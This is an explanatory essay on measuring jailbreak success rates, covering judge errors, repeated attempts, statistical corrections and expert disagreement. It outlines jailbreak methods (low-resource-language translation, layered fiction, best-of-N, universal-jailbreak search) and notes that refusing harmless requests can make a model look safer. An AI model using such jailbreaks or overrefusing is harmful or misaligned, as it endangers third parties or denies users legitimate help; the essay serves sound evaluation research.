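There is some evidence that judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), which noted that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely. Two judges often mistook these safe responses for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake with other models.

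Two judges in that paper also ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. A judge based on fixed rules gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Unless the judges defined success differently, at least one of them ranked the models wrongly, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

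The length of an answer may also affect how the judge grades it. HarmBench found that success rates fell when models were allowed to write longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect grading errors, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer would not normally make it harmless. If they are right, code could be especially prone to these errors, since a complete remote administration tool is much longer than a refusal or a few lines of advice.

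Differences between jailbreaks can be even larger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One method translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for refusal wording gave the translation method a 96% success rate, the highest of the eight. A Qwen3 model that also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest.

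The team's review of answers from one model, Vicuna, explains much of the gap. In 31 of 50 cases, Vicuna had translated the request back into English. These answers contained neither a refusal nor any help with the request.

A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation method a success rate of 62.7%, much higher than the Qwen3 judge did. But it recorded no successes for a method that hides requests inside layers of fiction, which the Qwen3 judge scored at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the individual answers, so they could not calculate the judges' error rates.

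*A Coin Flip for Safety* checked the HarmBench classifier against human labels, using sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. For requests without a jailbreak, the classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. These scores are low partly because the sample left out most of the easy refusals. Even so, the gap between the models is a reason not to use one error rate for both.

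Unequal errors may also explain a strange result in the MLCommons benchmark. Three of the eight models gave unsafe answers less often with jailbreaks than without them. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the disguised requests or may have recognised them as jailbreaks. Alternatively, the judges may have failed to decode some of the answers. Their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

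### Harmless requests in the test

A success rate can be wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 supposedly malicious requests are harmless, such as ordinary requests from a help desk for a remote administration tool. The model answers all 20. It also complies with 10% of the other 80 requests, which are truly malicious. A judge that correctly identifies every case of compliance will report:

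0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 10% = 28%

The model's true rate on malicious requests is 10%, but the reported rate is nearly three times as high. A better judge would not correct this error, because the judge decides whether the model complied, and the model did comply.

A share of 20% is plausible for some collections, since 21% of the requests in Young and Moody's second bank are ordinary-looking programming tasks from Scam2Prompt. A judge that checked only for compliance would count even a safe answer to one of these tasks as a successful attack.

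A model can also improve its score by refusing harmless requests. In the example, a second model that complied with the same 10% of malicious requests but refused all 20 harmless ones would score 8%. It would look much safer than the first model, although it differs only in refusing to help with legitimate work.

A high success rate without any jailbreak is a warning sign. In the large comparison by Chu and colleagues, whose political prompts Chouldechova and colleagues examined, models complied with between 31% and 52% of the 160 unmodified prompts, and with at least 80% in some categories. The adult content category included a question about how to use dating apps successfully, which a model could reasonably answer.

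A request's label can also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that unmodified JailbreakBench requests often succeeded on older models and sometimes on newer ones. It suggests that some of these requests may no longer break updated safety policies. Weak safeguards could also explain the successes, so an evaluator would have to read the requests to tell which explanation applies.

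The paper still treats every request as one the model should reject, and uses the results for comparisons. This is reasonable if the harmless requests affect all the attacks and defences being compared equally. In the first example, if a jailbreak raised the true rate on malicious requests from 10% to 50%, the reported rate would rise from 28% to 60%. The evaluator would correctly conclude that the jailbreak worked, but would report an increase of 32 points instead of 40.

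Comparing different categories of request is harder. A model might score worse on malware than on fraud because the malware requests include more dual-use tools. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that evaluators rarely check whether requests in different categories are equally difficult to refuse.

### Many attempts at each request

Some evaluators allow many attempts at each request and count it as a success if the judge flags any of the answers. This gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If every answer is harmless and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is:

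1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ, where n is the number of attempts

With a false positive rate of 3% and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

| Attempts per request | Chance of a false success at 1% FPR | At 3% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model may give similar answers to the same request, and a judge that grades one correctly will probably grade the others correctly too. In the extreme case, the judge always flags the answers to 3% of requests and never flags the rest, so the false success rate stays at 3% after any number of attempts. The real figure will usually fall between 3% and 78%.

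Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts per request increases. If a model gives three harmful answers to the same request, a judge that independently misses 23.6% of such answers will miss all three about 1% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore tend to raise the reported rate, even when the judge understates success on single answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this inflation. In one comparison, best-of-N, which tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction removes false alarms but cannot add successes that the judge missed. The human labels also counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, so the corrected rates do not measure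 working malware.

Some jailbreak methods use a judge's score to choose their next attempt. This can make grading errors more likely, because the search may find answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, where the Qwen3 model that graded the final answers had also guided some of the attacks.

### More attempts measure something different

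Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20% of requests when asked once. The first always complies with the same 20 requests out of 100 and always refuses the other 80. The second has a 20% chance of complying with any request each time it is asked. After 50 attempts per request, a perfect judge would find that the first model complied at least once with 20% of requests and the second with almost 100%. Both success rates are correct, but they don't measure how often a model complies when asked once.

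Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can produce an unfair comparison. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for the rival method GCG. The new method generated 392 answers to each request, using 49 combinations of settings, and then chose the most promising one for grading. GCG had only one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

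Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings, to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under most settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the answers more random.

More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed on a single attempt but gave others a small chance where they had almost none before. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate for single attempts. They had a large effect over 49 attempts because a small chance on each attempt adds up.

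The team also ran Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts without any jailbreak, trying each one 50 times at a very random setting. On a smaller Llama 2 model, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. Those rates also counted success in any of about 50 attempts, so much of the jailbreaks' apparent benefit may have come from asking repeatedly.

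The 83% probably overstates harm, since many of the prompts were not clearly harmful and the judge may have made errors. Nguyen and colleagues used the same classifier to grade a Llama 2 model's responses to 50 AdvBench requests, each sent 100 times. The classifier reported success on 80% of requests, compared with 100% for the refusal-wording judge and 50% for the Qwen3 judge. An informal manual review found success on about 42%.

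Still, repeated attempts found failures that a single attempt had missed. When the team made each of the 50 requests once, all three judges gave this model a success rate of zero. If the manual review is roughly right, the model would eventually give a harmful answer to about two in five of the requests, even without a jailbreak.

The number of attempts can also affect which jailbreak looks best. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites requests scored 64%, while the layered-fiction method scored 32% with one answer per request. When the team allowed each method up to five answers, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the fiction method rose to 66%. The team also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

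### When one success is enough

For some purposes, an evaluator does not need an accurate rate. If a model writes one working piece of ransomware, an attacker can reuse it many times. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers can use jailbreaks as an "existence proof" to show that a failure is possible without estimating how common it is.

This requires a confirmed success, because a judge's flag may be wrong. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and the judge has the leaderboard's overall error rates. Among 10,000 answers, the judge will flag about 76 harmful ones and 228 harmless ones, so three in four flags will be false. For code, an analyst can confirm a flagged answer by running it.

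Timm and colleagues argue that finding any universal jailbreaks in a severe area of misuse, such as cyberattacks, is a reason to improve safeguards. Across the five subjects tested, their random search found 63 against Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. False alarms are unlikely to explain these results, because a jailbreak had to work on at least 75% of 72 requests in a subject, and the judge wrongly marked only 2.3% of unsuccessful answers as successful overall. The judge's larger error was missing successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher.

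Missed successes matter more for the models that appeared to resist every attack. The team found no universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that they are harder to jailbreak than the other two models, but weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. The search left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The labelled sample also included only 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, which rarely gave harmful answers, so it provides little evidence of how often the judge misses a successful attack on those companies' models.

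## What can an evaluation do when its experts disagree?

An evaluator can prevent some grading errors by planning the test well and correct for others afterwards. Neither step helps much when experts disagree about what counts as malicious, so the evaluator also has to decide how to report that disagreement.

### Before anyone labels an answer

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend first writing down what the test measures. The description should cover what counts as success, which population of requests the result represents, and what the attacker can do. For example, an evaluator might define success as a working program that lets a stranger control a computer without its owner noticing. The requests might represent what people with little programming skill would ask for, and the attacker might be allowed one attempt at each.

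A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test could count an answer as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", which would be clear but useless. Nakamura and colleagues describe a trade-off between mechanical rules, such as counting a keyword, which are easy to repeat but tend to miss the concept, and rules that rely on judgement, which leave more room for disagreement. Labelling every program that intercepts keystrokes as malware would be very consistent, but it would mislabel ordinary keyboard-shortcut programs.

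Young and Moody recommend setting the rules for including requests before building a collection. They also propose a standard way to describe what the collection contains, such as how many requests include a jailbreak and how many are rewordings of others.

Maple and colleagues chose their requests partly by checking how several models responded to them. People then judged whether each request would suit the jailbreaks. This may give a more informative test of jailbreaks, but it fits poorly with the advice to define a population first, because requests chosen this way do not represent what any particular group of users would ask.

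### Collecting the labels

Raters should label independently at first. Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussing difficult texts during labelling, because discussion can create shared interpretations that are missing from the written rules. Raters can discuss their labels afterwards and improve the rules, which they should then test on new items.

The sources conflict on who the raters should be. Young and Moody recommend using a panel of language models from different companies and reporting Fleiss' kappa with a confidence interval. They say this would address the lack of human labels, although a model panel adds no human labels. Nakamura and colleagues question whether human labels should take priority. In 14 political science tasks, recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. That argument is weaker for code because an expert can run code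 as well as read it. If an evaluator does use a panel of models, people should still label a random sample of the items, including some on which the models agree.

The evaluator should keep every individual vote and the answer it refers to. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often cannot repair a faulty comparison later without very detailed records, which is why they had to run new experiments for their own paper. However, publishing everything could spread working attacks. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, which seems a sensible compromise.

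Raters also need a way to record that two labels are both reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. Suppose some experts and an LLM judge all consider both "harmful" and "harmless" reasonable labels for a remote administration tool that runs silently, but the form allows only one. If the experts choose "harmless" when unsure and the judge chooses "harmful", their labels will conflict even though their opinions match. Guerdan and colleagues prove that such forced choices are not enough to recover the raters' opinions, even if the raters make no mistakes.

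They recommend adding a "maybe" option or letting raters select every label they find reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. Young and Moody instead dropped "mixed" and "unclear" from their labels.

Guerdan and colleagues also compared five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data did not show which raters would have accepted more than one label, so the team tried several assumptions. In one, 30% of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Under that assumption, the usual method, which compares judges with the majority label, selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though its decisions about which comments to block matched people's only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. When the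 assumed share was 20% or less, Sonnet was the best choice. Making raters choose a single label can therefore lead an evaluator to the wrong judge, but this case does not show how often that happens, and none of the comments was code.

Finally, labels need dates and versions, as VirusTotal verdicts do. Young and Moody recommend releasing each collection in numbered versions with a stable format. The evaluator should also record the versions of the judge and its instructions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that practitioners' guides already recommend rerunning evaluations on the same human-labelled answers when the judge changes. Doing so would reveal much of the label drift caused by new judges.

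### Correcting the success rate

Medical researchers have long had to deal with tests that make mistakes. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results is a poor estimate of how many people are sick. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to adjust it. For a jailbreak test, their correction takes the formula for the expected attack success rate and solves it for the true rate:

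corrected rate = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting the false positive rate removes the score that a completely harmless model would get. Dividing by the gap between the two rates then stretches the remainder back to a scale from 0 to 100%. With the error rates of the MLCommons judges, an observed rate of 50% becomes:

(0.50 − 0.379) ÷ (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ 26%

The corrected rate is sensitive to the error rates. If the false positive rate were three points lower, the corrected rate would be 31%, and if it were three points higher, 21%. The closer the rates at which harmful and harmless answers are flagged, the smaller the formula's divisor and the larger the effect of any mistake. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails completely when harmless answers are as likely to be flagged as harmful ones.

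The error rates must also apply to the answers being tested. The MLCommons judges flagged 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks, which the formula would convert to −42%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, warns that a result below zero is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. The likely cause here is the unusually hard sample of labelled answers. An evaluator who rounded −42% up to zero would report that the models were perfectly safe, when the result shows only that the error rates did not apply.

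### How many expert labels does a correction need?

An evaluator usually estimates the judge's error rates from a few hundred labelled answers, so those rates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Its width depends mainly on:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

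Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* answers, *r* is the corrected rate, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that experts labelled.

Suppose a judge flags 500 of 1,000 answers. In a separate check, it catches 84 of 100 harmful answers and wrongly flags 38 of 100 harmless ones. The table shows the results of Lee and colleagues' method and some alternatives.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
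|---|---|---|
| Report the judge's figure | 50% | 47% to 53% |
| Correct it with 200 expert labels | 26% | 8% to 42% |
| Correct it with 2,000 expert labels and the same error rates | 26% | 18% to 34% |
| Have experts grade 200 random answers, without a judge | 26% | 20% to 32% |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest interval but is far from the truth. Having the judge grade more answers would barely narrow the interval for the correction with 200 expert labels. Even with unlimited answers, that interval would be about 9% to 41%, because there are so few expert labels.

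In this example, the evaluator would do better to drop the judge and have experts grade a random sample directly. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of expert time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than direct human grading. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. According to their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer must be right at least 85% of the time before it can have an advantage, and at 85% it has one only if the true rate is close to 50%.

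An evaluation needs fewer labels when its judge is more accurate. On cyber requests, the judge for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard caught 39 of 44 successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged none of 92 failures. If a judge with those results flagged 200 of 1,000 answers, the corrected rate would be about 23%, with an interval of 18% to 27%.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten harmful and ten harmless answers, to see which kind of mistake causes more uncertainty. The evaluator can then use most of the remaining labels on the answers where that mistake can occur. In the example with 200 labels, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so labelling more harmless answers would help most.

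### Can one set of error rates serve several models?

Expert labels are expensive, so measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every model would save money. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this even if one model gives far more harmful answers than another, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the error rates stay the same, and recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and jailbreak method where appropriate.

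Fiedler tested the shortcut on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, so the correct result was known. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. These are the estimates of its lead when Mistral Large was the judge:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
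| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting the raw verdicts with shared error rates therefore made the ranking more wrong, and the resulting interval would have given readers false confidence. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

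PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, although it overestimated the lead. It starts with expert labels on a sample of each model's own answers, then uses the judge's verdicts on the other answers to refine the estimate. If the judge is poor, the method gives those verdicts little weight and relies mostly on the expert labels.

Fiedler recommends measuring the gap between the judge's true and false positive rates for each model before using the same rates for all of them. A clear difference in this gap between models is a strong warning against sharing rates, but sharing can still be unsafe without one. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judge's gaps did not clearly differ, yet the correction with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

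PPI++ needs a random sample of the model's answers, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can use a sample with extra harmful answers, provided they are no harder to grade than usual. Fiedler's preference for PPI++ is therefore compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that a simpler version of the same approach becomes biased when the labelled answers contain an unusual share of correct ones. Choosing answers by the judge's verdicts, as the leaderboard did for two of its models, would bias both methods unless the evaluator adjusted for it.

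Checking every combination of model and jailbreak may require too many labelled answers. The 859 labelled answers in the MLCommons study came from twelve models and ten jailbreaks. An even split across the 120 combinations would give about seven answers each, far too few to estimate two error rates. Checking models and jailbreaks separately would give about 72 answers per model and 86 per jailbreak. This could reveal a large problem with one model, but not a problem that occurs only with a particular combination of model and jailbreak.

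### When the experts disagree about the rule

All these corrections treat the expert labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that either the experts do not disagree or the evaluator has already settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure.

In an invented example, experts examine 200 remote administration tools written by a model. They agree that 40 are harmful and 120 are harmless. The other 40 run silently, and the experts disagree about whether that makes them malicious. The judge flags 62 of the 200 tools (31%), of which 36 are harmful, 20 are disputed and six are harmless.

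| | Disputed tools count as harmful | Disputed tools count as harmless | Disputed tools left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tools | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 40 of 160 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 85% | 94% |
| Corrected rate if the judge reports 31% | 40% | 20% | 31% |

The corrected rate is 40% under the broad definition (80 of 200) and 20% under the narrow one (40 of 200), and each is exactly right for its definition. Labelling more tools would narrow the interval around each rate but would not bring the two closer together. The correction removes the judge's errors relative to a set of labels, but it cannot help anyone choose between two sets. The judge's accuracy does not help either, because it is 85% under both definitions.

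### Inferring a hidden label from the votes

Another approach treats the correct label as hidden and estimates it from several raters' votes. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979 for clinicians who recorded different answers about the same patients. It can start from the majority vote on each item and use those labels to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when no test for a disease is good enough to be the reference. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers that problem.

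With two possible labels, the method needs at least three raters. Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The method must estimate seven quantities: the share of harmful items and two error rates for each rater. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns, which is not enough.

This works only if the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose five judges grade 100 tools, 40 of them harmful. Two judges work independently and are each right 90% of the time. The other three use the same language model, so they all flag the 40 harmful tools and the same 20 harmless ones. The votes are best explained by 60 tools being harmful and the three matching judges never making a mistake. The method would also estimate that each independent judge misses about 37% of harmful tools, when the true figure is 10%. Antivirus engines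 that share technology could cause the same error. More elaborate models can allow for related raters, but the evaluator has to know or estimate how they are related.

The method also assumes that each item has one correct label. If three experts think silent running is malicious and two do not, it may treat the first group as accurate and the second as careless, and so count a disagreement about the rule as a difference in skill.

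### Majority votes, adjudication and exclusion

A majority vote is a good way to remove careless mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting works less well for disputes about rules, since the label then depends on who happens to be on the panel. If 40% of all experts considered silent tools malicious, a random panel of five would have a majority for that view about 32% of the time, so two careful evaluators could easily publish opposite labels for the same tool.

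In adjudication, another reviewer or a discussion decides the label. This suits factual disputes, which a reviewer can often settle by running the program. The reviewer should also examine some items that all the raters agreed on, in case they shared a mistake.

When experts disagree about a rule, the adjudicator should write the rule down and apply it to every similar item. If the evaluation tests a company's own policy, an expert reading of that policy can serve as the standard, as Chouldechova and colleagues suggest. This settles what the company's model should do, though people outside the company may still think the policy is wrong. The original votes remain useful because they show how many labels depended on the adjudicator's decision.

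Many researchers exclude disputed items, which raises the judge's measured accuracy without improving the judge. In the example with 200 tools, accuracy rises from 85% to 94% when the disputed tools are left out. If the evaluator then uses the error rates from the undisputed tools to correct the 31% for all 200, the result is still 31%, which is wrong under both definitions. The true rate among the 160 undisputed tools is 25%, but that figure does not cover silent tools. In tests of malicious code, the disputed items are often dual-use programs, and requests for these are the ones models most need to judge carefully.

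Exclusion can still be reasonable if the evaluator reports it and limits the conclusion to what remains. Maple and colleagues left one of their twelve jailbreaks out of the analysis because of a limitation in their automatic evaluator, and they state that the results cover only the other eleven. Readers know what is missing, but a model that was especially vulnerable to the excluded jailbreak would look safer than it is.

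### Reporting the disagreement

An evaluator can report a range instead of choosing one label for each disputed item. Counting all the disputed tools as harmless and then all of them as harmful gives a range of 20% to 40%. Nakamura and colleagues propose a more refined version, which uses disagreement between language models to identify ambiguous texts and allows for either label on those texts in the final estimate. This method does not need a correct answer for every item, but it assumes that the models will disagree on the items that divide people.

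The evaluator can also publish how many tools received each share of "harmful" votes. The average share alone would be misleading. If the experts split evenly on each silent tool, the average across all 200 tools is 30%, but it would also be 30% if every tool received 30% "harmful" votes.

Some decisions still require a cut-off, and Guerdan and colleagues regard choosing it as a matter of policy. A company might block possible ransomware if one expert in five considered the code harmful, but require a majority before blocking administration tools.

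Separate results for each named definition are often easier to use than a single range, especially for comparing models. Suppose one model scores 20% under the narrow definition and 40% under the broad one, while another scores 25% and 45%. The ranges overlap, but the second model is worse under both definitions, so the experts can agree on the ranking without settling their dispute. If the second model instead scored 25% and 30%, the ranking would depend on the definition, and the evaluator would have to report both results without naming a safer model.
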